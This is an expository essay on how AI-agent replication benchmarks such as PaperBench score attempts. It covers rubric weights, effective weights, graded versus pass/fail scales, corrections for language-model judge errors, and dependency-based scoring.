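Every node in a PaperBench rubric has a weight, which sets its importance relative to its siblings, the other nodes under the same parent. A node with a weight of 3 counts three times as much as a sibling with a weight of 1. Weights are directly comparable only among siblings. In the rubric for functional reward encodings, the node for implementing the methods has a weight of 3 and the leaf on sorting rewards into bins has a weight of 1, but they have different parents, so the weights alone don't show how much more the methods node matters.

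Weights reflect importance, not difficulty. Starace and colleagues want the score to reward agents that work on the most important parts of a paper first, even when those parts are easy to implement.

### From weights to shares of the score

PaperBench scores each parent as the weighted average of its children and repeats this up to the root. To find how much of the final score one leaf controls, take each node on the path down to the leaf, divide its weight by the total weight of all the nodes under the same parent, and multiply the results:

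effective weight = (w₁ ÷ S₁) × (w₂ ÷ S₂) × … × (wₙ ÷ Sₙ)

Here w₁ is the weight of the node just below the root, wₙ is the weight of the leaf, and each S is the total weight of the corresponding node and its siblings. The effective weights of all the leaves add up to 1, so the Replication Score is the sum of the effective weights of the leaves that pass.

A small rubric for a paper with two contributions might give a weight of 3 to the main result and a weight of 1 to an ablation, an experiment that removes part of the method to see whether that part matters. Each contribution would have three leaves, for writing the code, running it and matching the paper's result.

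| Contribution | Leaf | Leaf weight | Calculation | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main result (3) | Code | 2 | 3/4 × 2/4 | 0.375 |
| Main result (3) | Run | 1 | 3/4 × 1/4 | 0.1875 |
| Main result (3) | Match | 1 | 3/4 × 1/4 | 0.1875 |
| Ablation (1) | Code | 1 | 1/4 × 1/4 | 0.0625 |
| Ablation (1) | Run | 1 | 1/4 × 1/4 | 0.0625 |
| Ablation (1) | Match | 2 | 1/4 × 2/4 | 0.125 |

Matching the ablation's result has a leaf weight of 2 and matching the main result has a leaf weight of 1, but the main result is worth more because its parent has three times the weight of the ablation's parent.

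Suppose an agent writes correct code for both contributions and runs the main experiment, but gets the wrong result and never runs the ablation. It earns 0.375 + 0.1875 + 0.0625 = 0.625, or 62.5%.

Adding a node lowers the effective weight of its siblings and the leaves below them. If the writers add a second ablation with a weight of 1, the main result's share falls from 3/4 to 3/5, and the effective weight of its code leaf falls from 0.375 to 0.3, even though the leaf's own weight hasn't changed. Adding a level also lowers the effective weight of each leaf below it, unless the new level has only one child. If the writers instead divide the main code leaf into equal leaves for preparing the data and training the model, each has an effective weight of 0.1875. In a tree where every parent has four equally weighted children, a leaf five levels below the root controls about 0.1% of the score.

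Dilution can be useful because it stops a large group of leaves from dominating the score. If a grid of 300 experiments sits under a node that controls a quarter of the score, the whole grid is worth 25% whether the writers give it one leaf or 300. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests agents on building financial spreadsheets, does the same by fixing each category's share of the score. When a criterion doesn't apply to a task, its weight goes to the others in its category. With all 129 criteria in use, the effective weights range from 0.08% for saving the file in the right format to 10.36% for an accurate final calculation.

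Writers who set weights one group of siblings at a time can change a requirement's importance by accident. Adding ten leaves under one node makes each existing leaf there count for less, and nothing in the file records the change. These writers should therefore also list the effective weights of all the leaves and check whether the order makes sense.

### The same work under different weights

Suppose the writers had considered the ablation as important as the main result and weighted the two branches equally. The agent has completed 75% of the main branch, by weight, and 25% of the ablation branch, so the same work would score 50%, which is 12.5 points lower than before.

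Changing the weights affects a score more when the attempt's branch scores are further apart. Here the main branch's share falls by 0.25 and the two branches' scores differ by 0.5, so the attempt loses 0.25 × 0.5, or 12.5 points. An attempt that had completed 60% of each branch would score 60% under any weighting. Uneven attempts are common when agents write far more code than they successfully run.

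Weights can also determine which of two attempts scores higher. Suppose a second agent writes the code for the main result but never runs it, then completes the whole ablation. It also scores 62.5% under the original weights. If the contributions count equally, the second agent scores 75% and leads the first by 25 points. If the main result's weight rises above 3, the second agent falls behind. We can't tell from the two repositories which is the better replication, because that depends on how much the ablation matters to the paper.

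In PaperBench, the paper's author helps the rubric's writers decide the weights. Starace and colleagues concede that other rubrics would be "no less valid", so a score of 62.5% is one of several defensible scores for the same repository. Not every set of weights is reasonable, though. A rubric that gave an ablation ten times the weight of the main result would misrepresent most papers.

### How much weight code carries in PaperBench

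The scores that Starace and colleagues report for each requirement type allow a rough estimate of how much of the weight sits on code. If c, e and r are the shares of the total weight on Code Development, Execution and Result Match leaves, then

total score = c × code score + e × execution score + r × result score

In the setup that made agents use all their time, o1 scored 43.3% on the code leaves and 24.4% overall. If c is the code leaves' share of the total weight, they contributed 43.3 × c points to the overall score. That can't exceed 24.4, so c is at most about 0.56. o1 also scored 4.5% on Execution and 0% on Result Match. Even if all the remaining weight were on Execution, c would have to be at least 0.51 to produce the overall score.

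These limits are approximate, because the calculation divides averages over 20 papers, each with its own code share. Papers on which o1 wrote more good code influence the result more. The calculation also assumes that the scores by type use the rubrics' own weights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores in the main experiment, 35.4% on code and 21.0% overall, give a slightly higher range of 0.57 to 0.59. The best human attempts on three of the papers give 0.40 to 0.51, which suggests that the share varies a good deal between papers.

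Code therefore probably accounts for a little over half of the weight in the average PaperBench score. It makes up 44% of all the leaves, but 53% if every paper counts equally. So the writers' weights seem to have produced roughly the same balance between code and results as equal weights would have.

Starace and colleagues publish the number of leaves of each type but not their weight. Their rubrics are public, and the Inspect Evals version of PaperBench downloads them automatically, so anyone can calculate the average weight of the code leaves exactly. This involves multiplying the weights down each path to get each code leaf's effective weight, adding up those weights in each rubric, and averaging the 20 totals.

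Other benchmarks divide the credit very differently. Across the ten agents in *PAPERBENCHX*, the average scores were 63% for modeling, 62% for execution and 43% for validation, which covers analyzing the output and supporting the paper's claim with numbers. The overall average was 49%. Applied to these averages, the same kind of calculation puts about two thirds of the weight on validation. An attempt that models and runs everything correctly but validates nothing would score around a third on *PAPERBENCHX*, while correct code alone could earn more than half on PaperBench. Percentages from the two benchmarks are therefore not on the same scale, even though both use a weighted rubric and a clean rerun.

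### Weighting by difficulty

An evaluator could instead give more weight to harder requirements. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, a study of how researchers should publish for AI readers. They propose replacing papers with structured packages for agents, which contain the claims, code, raw results and a record of failed attempts. To test the idea, they asked two agents, both using Claude Sonnet 4.6, to reproduce results from 15 PaperBench papers. One agent received the packages, and the other received the ordinary papers with their authors' code where available.

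Each paper had ten tasks. Across all papers, 50 tasks were easy, 49 medium and 51 hard. A language model marked each requirement as met, partly met or not met, without access to the identity of the agent that had done the work. Points on easy, medium and hard tasks had weights in the ratio 1:2:3. The last row below uses a plain average of the three levels instead of these weights.

| | Package | Paper and code |
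|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 85.1% | 80.2% |
| Medium tasks | 68.5% | 62.9% |
| Hard tasks | 54.5% | 46.0% |
| Weighted 1:2:3 | 64.4% | 57.4% |
| Levels weighted equally | 69.4% | 63.0% |

Weighting by difficulty lowers both scores by five or six points and widens the gap slightly, from 6.3 points to 7.0. Liu and colleagues chose the weights to emphasize harder tasks, where they expected the package to help most, so the choice favors their proposal. But the effect is small, and the package scores higher either way. A bigger concern is that Liu and colleagues built the packages partly from PaperBench's rubrics, which also supplied the grading requirements. This may explain some of the advantage.

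The reason given for the weights is sensible if the aim is to compare agents. Most agents can set up an environment or load a model, so those tasks do little to distinguish them. Training runs and comparisons between methods distinguish them much better.

However, weighting tasks by difficulty is a poor way to measure how much of a paper an agent has replicated. A plotting routine can be hard to get right but unimportant, while a one-line change to a loss function can be the paper's whole contribution. Difficulty also depends on who is doing the work and when. A task that was hard for agents in early 2025 may be easy now, so evaluators would have to keep updating the weights, and scores from different years would no longer be comparable.

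Some requirements are hard only because the paper omits something. Liu and colleagues had a language model compare 8,921 PaperBench requirements, including those for three extra papers, with the text of the papers. The model classified only 45% of them as fully specified, and just 37% of the code requirements. Missing settings, such as learning rates, were the most common gap. If these requirements get more weight because they are hard, agents earn more credit for guessing what the paper left out. PaperBench's addenda fill some of these gaps, but a benchmark without addenda would leave them all open.

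In the example tree, suppose code, run and match leaves have weights of 1, 2 and 3 in both branches, and the main result still counts three times as much as the ablation. The attempt that scored 62.5% now scores 42%, because it passed the easiest leaves.

### Equal weights

With equal weights, nobody has to defend a judgment about importance, but a part of the rubric then counts for more just because it has more requirements. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives an example with two chatbot answers. One correctly names Paris as the capital of France, and the other names the wrong city but has a heading and a friendly closing. With equal weights the wrong answer wins, because two minor criteria outweigh the essential one. Overlapping criteria cause a related problem, since an answer gets credit several times for the same quality.

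Both problems would be severe in a replication rubric that weighted every leaf equally. In the rubric on physics-informed networks, the 1,815 leaves that check whether a step ran would account for 92% of the score. Equal weights are safer when applied among siblings at each level, because the tree then limits how much any large group can contribute. The rubric's writers still influence the result through how they group the requirements.

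A middle course is to use a few labels with fixed weights. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on the work of junior investment bankers, with an average of 150 criteria per task. Experienced bankers labeled each criterion as nice to have, minor, major or critical, which gave it a weight of 1, 3, 5 or 10. A label is easier to discuss than a number, and it has the same meaning throughout the rubric, unlike a PaperBench weight. But the criteria form a single list, with no categories to cap their combined weight, so four minor criteria can outweigh a critical one.

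Importance is the best of the three principles for estimating how close an attempt came to a full reproduction, because a reproduction is supposed to reproduce the paper's contributions. It is also the most subjective, so an evaluator who uses it needs to know how much the results depend on the chosen weights.

### How much the choice of weights changes the results

Changing the weights usually affects agents' scores more than their ranking. In PaperBench's main experiment in 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 21.0% and o1 averaged 13.2%. If code, execution and results had each carried a third of the weight, Claude would still have led, but with 12.6% to o1's 8.4%. o1 did better on Execution leaves, but it would have overtaken Claude only if code had carried less than about a fifth of the weight.

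Older work on measurement helps explain why rankings often stay the same when the weights change. Wainer, in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (1976), and Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), argued that equal weights often predict an outcome nearly as well as carefully chosen ones. Equal weights work best when the parts of a score tend to rise and fall together, and an agent that is better on every part ranks first under any positive weights.

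Tests of other rubrics mostly fit this pattern. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) gives equal weight to a pass rate on checkable facts and an average mark for reasoning. Four alternative weightings, some of which reduced the pass rate's share to a quarter or less, changed the agents' average scores by less than 1.5 points and left their order unchanged, but this is a weak test because it included only three agents. *ReFigBench* (2026), in which agents rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, provides a stronger test. It ranks ten combinations of models and tools under twelve sets of weights, and the rank correlation with the original order never falls below 0.95.

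Close comparisons are less stable. *ReFigBench* also measures whether a change in workflow helps or hurts a given model. The default weights show no effect for MiniMax-M3 because the effect changes from positive to negative almost exactly at the default weight for editability. A slightly different weight would have shown a gain or a loss. A small change in weights would likewise break the tie between the two attempts in the example tree.

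Changing the weights can also change rankings substantially when the parts of a score measure different abilities. *RubricAtlas* (2026) grades research reports on two tiers of criteria, consensus and differentiating. When the two tiers count equally, the ranking of agents agrees closely with the main ranking (0.96 on Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). When the consensus tier counts double, agreement falls to 0.73. When only the consensus tier counts, agreement falls to 0.60 and GLM replaces Claude in first place.

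None of these tests covers replication attempts. PaperBench rankings may have been fairly stable in 2025 because almost all the credit came from code, so under any reasonable weights an agent's rank depended mostly on how much correct code it wrote. As more agents write good code, rankings will depend more on differences in execution and results, and the weights on those leaves could then matter more.

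### Checking a set of weights

Weights reflect a judgment about importance, which evaluators can test. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes asking a panel of experts to rate how necessary each criterion is, then checking whether the weights rank the criteria in the same order. A negative correlation between the ratings and the weights means that the rubric tends to give more credit for less necessary criteria. The author who helped with a PaperBench rubric may care more about some of the paper's contributions than other researchers would, so ratings from several specialists who have read the paper but did not write it could provide a useful comparison.

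The same guide also suggests checking how much of the score an attempt can keep if it fails one core criterion and meets all the others. In the example tree, an attempt that does everything except match the main result keeps 81%. The figure will almost certainly be higher in a large rubric. PaperBench averages 28 Result Match leaves per paper. If all 28 were core criteria, at least one would be worth no more than 1/28 of the score, and an attempt that failed only that leaf would keep at least 96%.

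Larger weights can't fix this for every core criterion at once, because the shares must add up to 1. Lau and colleagues had the same problem even though they gave critical criteria ten times the weight of optional ones. The best model they tested, GPT-5.4, met more than half of the criteria but passed every critical one on only 2% of tasks. They report that even work scoring above 95% can be unfit to send to a client. If failing one requirement makes a replication worthless, the rubric needs a pass/fail condition for that requirement as well as a weight.

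Evaluators can also test the weights on attempts of known quality. In *PAPERBENCHX*, experts score successful, partly successful and invalid attempts at a task before admitting it, and revise the rubric if the scores don't separate the three kinds properly. An invalid attempt that produces plausible numbers is especially useful, because a high score for it would show that the rubric gives too much weight to superficial requirements.

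Finally, an evaluator can vary the weights and report how the scores change. *ARA* (2026), a system that assesses how reproducible a paper is from its text, draws random weights close to the defaults and measures how much each paper's score changes and, separately, how stable the ranking is. The same analysis of a replication rubric would need only the tree of weights and the pass or fail grade for each leaf, without new attempts or grading. *ReproScore* (2026), which assesses research software, stores its weights in a separate, numbered file so that an institution with different priorities can substitute its own and recalculate old scores. PaperBench's rubrics are public, so evaluators who publish the grades of individual leaves already make this possible.

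## Grading each requirement: scales, level of detail and grading errors

A leaf's weight limits how much it can add to the score, and its grade determines how much of that the attempt earns. In PaperBench (Starace et al.), the grade is always 1 or 0. The judge first describes what a correct submission would contain, then compares the files with that description and assigns the grade. Unless the judge is lenient, a submission that nearly meets a requirement gets the same zero as one that ignores it.

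### Five levels instead of two

*SA-Bench* grades code without running it and gives each of its 1,491 requirements one of five marks. The examples for the lower four marks come from the instructions to its judge.

| Mark | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The code implements the whole requirement | The learning rate is exactly the paper's 0.001 |
| 0.75 | The core is right but a detail differs | The learning rate is 0.003 instead of 0.001 |
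| 0.5 | The main logic is there but an important part is missing | The right loss function lacks its regularization term |
| 0.25 | A different approach replaces the core | The code uses another loss function altogether |
| 0 | The code has nothing relevant or contradicts the paper | None of the three required comparison methods exists |

Suppose a leaf worth 2% of the total score requires a learning rate of 0.001, and the submission uses 0.003. The learning rate sets how far each training step changes the network. Under the five-level scale, the submission earns 1.5 points. A pass/fail judge would give it nothing if they read the requirement literally, or the full 2 points if they considered the difference immaterial.

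The middle mark seems the fairest if the error matters only a little, but tripling the learning rate might leave one experiment's results unchanged and stop another from training at all. *SA-Bench* grades by the size of the numerical error. A value within three times the paper's counts as a minor deviation, and a larger error of the same order of magnitude scores 0.5. A learning rate of 0.0031 would therefore drop to 0.5. The boundaries between five levels are still arbitrary, but falling on the wrong side of one lowers the score by less than it would with fewer levels.

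The judge's mistakes also shift the average score less on a graded scale than on a pass/fail one. People checked 200 randomly chosen marks against the evidence and agreed with about 87% of them. The disagreements were mostly about methods, where the judge had to decide whether the core was incomplete (0.5) or missing (0.25). If the other 13% were all one level too high, the average score would be about 0.03 too high. On a pass/fail scale, the same share of wrong grades in one direction would shift it by 0.13. Even an error of 0.03 matters, because the best two of the 12 combinations of model and agent software scored 0.301 and 0.282.

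*SA-Bench* weights a paper's requirements equally, so a paper's score is the average of its marks. Across all 12 combinations the average is 0.221. The published rates for each kind of requirement imply that about 39% of the marks are 0, 44% are 0.25, 12% are 0.5 or 0.75, and 5% are 1. Nearly half of the credit comes from marks of 0.25, which mean that the code replaces the core of what the paper describes. The same code would average about 5% if only a full mark counted as a pass, and about 18% if 0.5 were enough.

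Giving a quarter mark for the wrong method is useful for diagnosis, because it separates agents that attempted a requirement from agents that skipped it. It is harder to justify counting that mark as a quarter of a replication. Graded rubrics can give almost every attempt some credit. In *scBench-Long* (2026), a biology benchmark, all but two of 1,068 runs scored above zero on the rubric, but only 11.7% passed the final-answer test.

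Other benchmarks use different scales. *PAPERBENCHX* lets a leaf take any score from 0 to 1, and Liu and colleagues gave half credit for partly met requirements. A finer scale records more about each leaf, but it requires the judge to make finer distinctions, and some of these, such as the difference between 0.6 and 0.7, are hard to explain.

Evaluators can also record both kinds of grade. In *ResearchFlow-Eval* (2026), which tests agents on whole research projects, the judge rates how far a run advances each claim and separately decides whether the evidence establishes it. Only the ratings count toward the score, but readers can use the verdicts to see which claims the agent established.

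### Grading numbers by closeness

A program can grade numerical results. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents the original data and a description of the methods from 48 social science papers, but not the code or the results. The agents had to fill in blank copies of the papers' tables. A program then compared each cell with the published one and gave it a letter grade.

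| Grade | Points | Difference from the published number | Example if the paper reports 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Under 2% | 0.495 |
| B | 4 | 2% to under 20% | 0.45 |
| C | 3 | 20% to under 40% | 0.35 |
| D | 2 | 40% to under 60% | 0.25 |
| E | 1 | 60% or more, or the wrong sign | 0.10 or −0.50 |
| F | 0 | No number | Blank |

Percentage errors are misleading when the published number is close to zero. If the paper reports 0.0001 and the agent gets 0.0003, the error is 200% but probably doesn't matter. For published values smaller than 0.001 in absolute value, the program therefore uses the absolute difference, and a difference under 0.002 earns an A. The program also tries to correct mismatched units, such as a figure that is ten times too large. Many of the largest errors still seem to come from units, for example when the paper reports dollars and the data are in cents.

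The program averages the points within each table and then across the tables in a paper, but it leaves out the F grades. An agent that fills in ten cells of a 100-cell table perfectly and leaves the rest blank therefore gets an A for that table. If the blanks counted as zeros, the average would be 0.5 points, which is barely an E. The agents produced only 66% to 90% of the cells. When Kohler and colleagues included the missing cells in the averages, grades fell and a different agent ranked first at the paper level. PaperBench avoids this problem because a leaf for a missing result fails.

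Broad bands also hide variation between runs. Kohler and colleagues had two agents attempt 20 of the papers three times each. For more than 80% of the tables, an agent's grades stayed within one letter across runs. But 25% to 32% of the pairs of individual regression coefficients differed between runs by more than 1.96 times the original standard error, a gap statisticians would normally take seriously.

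The bands would need changing for machine learning. Salunkhe and colleagues use the example of an image classifier with a published accuracy of 79.42%. An attempt that reached 64% would get a B for being about 19% below that figure, but a loss of 15 percentage points could easily make the method worse than the ones it was supposed to beat. A rubric for accuracies could instead compare the difference from the published accuracy with the improvement that the paper claims over its best competitor.

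### How fine the leaves need to be

The grading scale also affects how finely the rubric's writers must divide the tree. With pass/fail grades, they need many narrow leaves to give credit for a partly finished grid of experiments. A single leaf graded on a finer scale could give similar credit if the judge checks every setting and combines the results properly.

Even on a graded scale, broad requirements rarely receive full marks. In *SA-Bench*, requirements about numerical settings, which often concern a single value, average 0.290 and receive full marks 9.7% of the time. Requirements about experimental protocol, which can each cover a dataset, several comparison methods and the measures of success, average 0.160 and receive full marks 0.7% of the time. Protocols may also be harder to implement, so the number of details probably explains only part of the gap.

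A more detailed rubric costs more to grade, and Starace and colleagues tested how much detail they could remove. They cut the rubric tree off at a chosen depth and merged everything below each cut into one long requirement. The judge, o3-mini, then scored each merged requirement from 0 to 1. Merging saves money mainly because the judge makes fewer decisions and so writes less.

The reported results are for one submission, an attempt to replicate a reinforcement learning paper whose full rubric has 361 leaves. Cutting the tree at depth 3 reduced the cost of grading tenfold and barely changed the total score. A similar saving on an average PaperBench submission would cut the cost from $66 to less than $7.

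Starace and colleagues call this a preliminary result and say that pruning gave unsatisfactory results in other cases. A match between totals is also weak evidence that the judge graded the parts correctly. If it scores one branch 20 points too high and an equally weighted branch 20 points too low, the errors cancel in the total. Merging also makes the judge estimate an overall level of success, instead of leaving a formula to add up separate verdicts. And a score of 0.6 for 40 merged requirements doesn't show a developer what to fix.

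Starace and colleagues expect that rubrics will need less detail as judges become more reliable. That seems plausible, and the best models are now far stronger than o3-mini. Before using a pruned rubric, an evaluator should grade a varied set of submissions with both it and the full rubric, then compare the scores branch by branch. The full rubric would still be useful for submissions near a pass mark and for diagnosing an agent's failures.

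### How grading errors change the total

A judge can fail a leaf that the submission meets or pass one that it doesn't. Suppose the judge passes a met leaf with probability t and an unmet leaf with probability f. If s is the true share of the weight on leaves that the submission meets, the score will on average be

observed score = t × s + f × (1 − s)

The first term is the credit given for met requirements, and the second is the credit given for unmet ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same relationship for pass/fail grading by language models in general. The relationship applies to a weighted rubric as long as the judge is equally accurate on heavily and lightly weighted leaves.

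For illustration, take a judge that passes 85% of met leaves and 5% of unmet ones.

| True score | Average observed score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 5% | 9% |
| 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 90% | 77% |
| 100% | 85% |

The judge passes 5% of unmet leaves (f) and 85% of met ones (t), so it overrates weak attempts and underrates strong ones. When an attempt's true score is 5%, most leaves are unmet, so wrong passes add 4.75 points and wrong failures subtract only 0.75. At a true score of 90%, wrong passes add only 0.5 points and wrong failures subtract 13.5. The errors cancel out when the true score is f ÷ (f + 1 − t), which is 25% for this judge.

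Differences between attempts also shrink, because the observed score rises by only t − f, or 0.8 points, for each point of real improvement. Even a perfect attempt would average 85% with this judge, so a pass mark of 90% would be almost impossible to reach.

Using hundreds of leaves reduces random error but doesn't remove this bias. If a rubric has 400 equally weighted leaves and the judge's mistakes are independent, an attempt with a true score of 90% will typically score within about 1.7 points of 77%. With four leaves, it would typically score within about 17 points of 77%. The scores center on 77% in both cases because adding leaves doesn't change how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. Averaging several gradings of the same submission has the same limitation.

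Even the random error may shrink less than this calculation suggests, because a few heavily weighted leaves can dominate the score and one misunderstanding can affect many leaves. For example, if a PaperBench submission is too long for the judge to read in full, the judge ranks the files by relevance to the leaf being graded and reads only the top ten. If it repeatedly overlooks an important file, it may fail every leaf that depends on that file.

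Evaluators can often reduce false passes only by increasing false failures, and vice versa. *SA-Bench* tells its judge to prefer lower marks unless the code clearly contains the required mechanism. Simple rules also score 30–40% of the requirements as zero before the judge sees them, for reasons such as a missing keyword. These measures should prevent many false passes, but they may also penalize correct code that uses unexpected names. Graded scales are also biased at the extremes, since any error lowers the mark of a fully met requirement and raises the mark of a completely unmet one.

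An evaluator who knows t and f can reverse the calculation:

true score = (observed score − f) ÷ (t − f)

For an observed 77%, this gives (0.77 − 0.05) ÷ 0.8, or 90%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language-model judges.

Evaluators have to estimate t and f from leaves that people have also graded. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a judge passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. When the observed score is 30%, narrowing the confidence interval to 10 points takes about 200 human-graded examples, even if the judge has graded an unlimited number of answers. That is nearly half the leaves in an average PaperBench rubric. A replication benchmark would probably need more human-graded examples, because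 leaves from the same submission tend to pass or fail together.

The judge's error rates can also differ between agents. Suppose two agents both have a true score of 50%, but one writes incorrect code that looks more convincing, so the judge passes 15% of its unmet leaves instead of 5%. That agent scores 50% and the other scores 45%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that correcting both scores with the same error rates can bias the comparison. This is a realistic risk for replication, since Gerek and colleagues found that failing patches from better coding systems received higher rubric scores. Evaluators who compare agents should therefore check the judge against human-graded leaves from each agent.

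### Which leaves the judge gets wrong

PaperBench's judge is least accurate on code. Starace and colleagues had people grade partial replications of five papers on each leaf requirement, then compared the judge's grades with theirs using the F1 score. A perfect judge scores 1, and random guessing scored slightly under 0.5.

| Requirement type | F1 score for o3-mini |
|---|---|
| Code Development | 0.72 |
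| Execution | 0.82 |
| Result Match | 0.94 |
| All leaves | 0.83 |

This order makes sense because the judge can usually check a result by comparing a finding in the paper with a small table of output, while to check code it may have to follow a method through several files and decide whether an unfamiliar implementation is equivalent to the paper's. The figure for results may be less certain than the others, though, because rubrics contain relatively few Result Match leaves.

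In early 2025, agents earned almost all their credit on code leaves, which were the ones the judge was most likely to grade wrongly. Stronger judges have probably reduced these errors since, but an evaluator would need to test the current judge to know by how much.

An F1 score can't replace t and f in the formula, because it doesn't separate false passes from false failures. Evaluators need both rates for each type of leaf. Suppose code leaves carry 55% of the weight, and the judge passes 80% of those that are met and 15% of those that aren't. On all other leaves, it passes 95% of those that are met and 2% of those that aren't. An attempt that meets every code requirement and no others has a true score of 55% but an observed score of 45%. An attempt that meets 55% of the requirements of every type has the same true score but an observed score of 52%. Correcting each type separately would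 bring both scores back to 55%, but correcting both totals with a single pair of rates would leave a gap between them.

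## Combining the grades into one score

Once the judge has graded every leaf 1 or 0, PaperBench averages the scores up the tree, using this formula for each parent:

score of parent = (w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + … + wₖ × sₖ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here s₁ to sₖ are the children's scores and w₁ to wₖ are their weights. A program calculates the scores recursively, starting at the leaves and working up to the root. The root's score is the Replication Score.

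Starace and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a small tree that scores 55%. A root with two contributions, weighted 3 and 2, could also get this score. If a submission passes three quarters of the first contribution by weight and one quarter of the second, the root scores (3 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.25) ÷ 5, or 55%. A submission that passes one quarter of the first and all of the second gets the same score, (3 × 0.25 + 2 × 1) ÷ 5.

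PaperBench's main result is the plain average of the 20 papers' scores, so each paper accounts for 5% of it. If all 8,316 leaves counted equally instead, the rubric on physics-informed networks would account for 24% of the result and the smallest rubric for 0.8%. *SaaSBench* (Ren, Zou and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on building business software from scratch, averages its tasks equally for the same reason, since they are worth anywhere from 174 to 1,489 points. As a side effect, equal averaging gives more weight to leaves in small rubrics. In PaperBench, an average leaf in the smallest rubric has about 28 times as much influence on the main result as one in the largest.

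An evaluator can keep this formula and change the grades that go into it. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of how well agents design software specifications, uses PaperBench's weighted tree but gives a leaf −1 if the answer contradicts it. With three leaves weighted 2, 1 and 3, an answer that meets the first and third and omits the second scores 5/6, or 83%. If it contradicts the second, it scores 4/6, or 67%. In PaperBench, an agent loses the same amount for implementing a component wrongly as for leaving it out.

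### What averaging assumes

In a weighted average, credits add. Each leaf that passes contributes its effective weight, whatever happens elsewhere in the tree.

Success in one part of the tree can therefore offset failure in another, by an amount that depends on the weights. In the earlier example tree, the main result counts three times as much as the ablation. An agent that fails to match the main result loses 18.75 points, but it can more than make up the loss by completing the ablation, which is worth 25, even though the ablation may mean little without a correct main result.

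The formula also assumes that the value of passing one leaf doesn't depend on whether another passes. This is different from statistical independence. Even if two leaves always pass or fail together, averaging them causes no problem as long as each pass has value by itself. The assumption often holds for separate contributions, such as experiments on two unrelated datasets. It's much less plausible within a single experiment, where the result is only meaningful if the right code produced it.

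*PAPERBENCHX* still used a weighted sum in October 2026, and describes its leaves as "independently assessable scientific requirements". But a requirement that is easy to assess independently may be worthless on its own, like a matching number that a script copied from the paper. *PAPERBENCHX* partly addresses this by giving credit for a reported measurement only if the rerun also produces the raw output and the analysis that derives the measurement from that output.

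The leaves in PaperBench also depend on one another. The order of the children loosely reflects these dependencies, but the formula doesn't use it, so a result can earn credit even when the code for it has failed. Starace and colleagues suggest dependency graphs as a possible solution.

Outside the tree, PaperBench does enforce two dependencies, through its penalties for a missing reproduce.sh and for using a blacklisted website.

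### Adding dependencies to the score

Researchers have since built dependency graphs for scoring other kinds of work. The most direct example is from Ren and colleagues, whose 30 software tasks have 5,370 checks in total. Each check lists the checks that must pass before it can run. A program sorts them so that prerequisites come first, then runs them one at a time on the finished software. If a check fails, the program skips every check that depends on it.

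A skipped check scores zero and its points stay in the denominator, so it lowers the score as much as a failed check. Ren and colleagues present skipping as a way to avoid penalizing one basic error repeatedly, but if the application never starts, the agent still loses the points for everything that needed it to run. Skipping does make diagnosis easier, because the log contains one root cause instead of hundreds of apparent failures.

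The rule is also fairly lenient. Some checks award points for each of several steps, and a check counts as passed if the agent earns any points on it. An agent that completes one step out of five can still go on to the checks that depend on all five.

*Interlock* (2026), which concerns agents on long tasks, accounts for dependencies between criteria after grading. It multiplies the credit for each criterion by the credit for every criterion it depends on. Since each grade is 1 or 0, failing one criterion removes the credit for all those that depend on it.

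A softer version reduces the credit without removing it. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, study rubrics that score a language model's answers during training. Their term for the problem is false credit propagation, meaning that a criterion earns credit although the condition that would justify it is missing. Their remedy adjusts each grade as follows:

adjusted credit = grade × (q + (1 − q) × k)

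Here q is the adjusted credit of the prerequisite, and k is the share of credit that survives if the prerequisite fails completely. Lv and colleagues set k at 0.2 for strong prerequisites and 0.6 for weak ones. Suppose a judge gives a result a grade of 0.9, and the code it strongly depends on has an adjusted credit of 0.5. The result then earns 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 0.54. If a criterion has several prerequisites, the formula multiplies its grade by one such factor for each.

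This helps only if the graph is right. When Lv and colleagues rewired the dependencies at random, the trained model scored 55.8 on a medical benchmark, slightly below the 56.7 it scored with no graph. With the proper graph and soft discounting, it scored 62.9. A language model can draft such a graph, but people who checked 180 of the study's dependencies judged about 8% invalid, and nobody measured how many were missing.

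Rubric writers can avoid a graph by putting the condition into the text of the requirement. A result leaf could then require both that the accuracy matches and that the paper's method produced it. Lv and colleagues also tested this approach. Their scores, averaged over three benchmarks and two models, were 66.5 for the plain average, 70.2 for rewritten criteria, and 73.3 for soft discounting. For rewriting to work on results in PaperBench, the evaluators would also have to show the judge the source code, which it doesn't see when it grades a Result Match leaf.

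### Gates and critical requirements

A dependency affects only the leaves downstream of it. A gate can remove all the credit in a branch, or in the whole attempt.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the AI company Cognition that uses gates heavily. It has 150 programming tasks, written by maintainers of well-known open-source projects, and tests whether a maintainer would accept the agent's code. The maintainer labels each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. Blockers are anything that would stop a maintainer from accepting the change, such as wrong behavior or edits to unrelated files. Most style and readability criteria are non-blockers. If the code fails any blocker, it scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted total of the criteria it meets.

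Unlike in PaperBench, partial credit here therefore only separates acceptable solutions of different quality, and an agent that gets closer to an acceptable solution without reaching one gets no credit. The average score is also harder to interpret. In June 2026 the best model averaged 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, which could mean near-perfect code on about one task in seven or mediocre but acceptable code on more tasks. Lu and colleagues use the pass rate as a second measure, which helps distinguish these cases.

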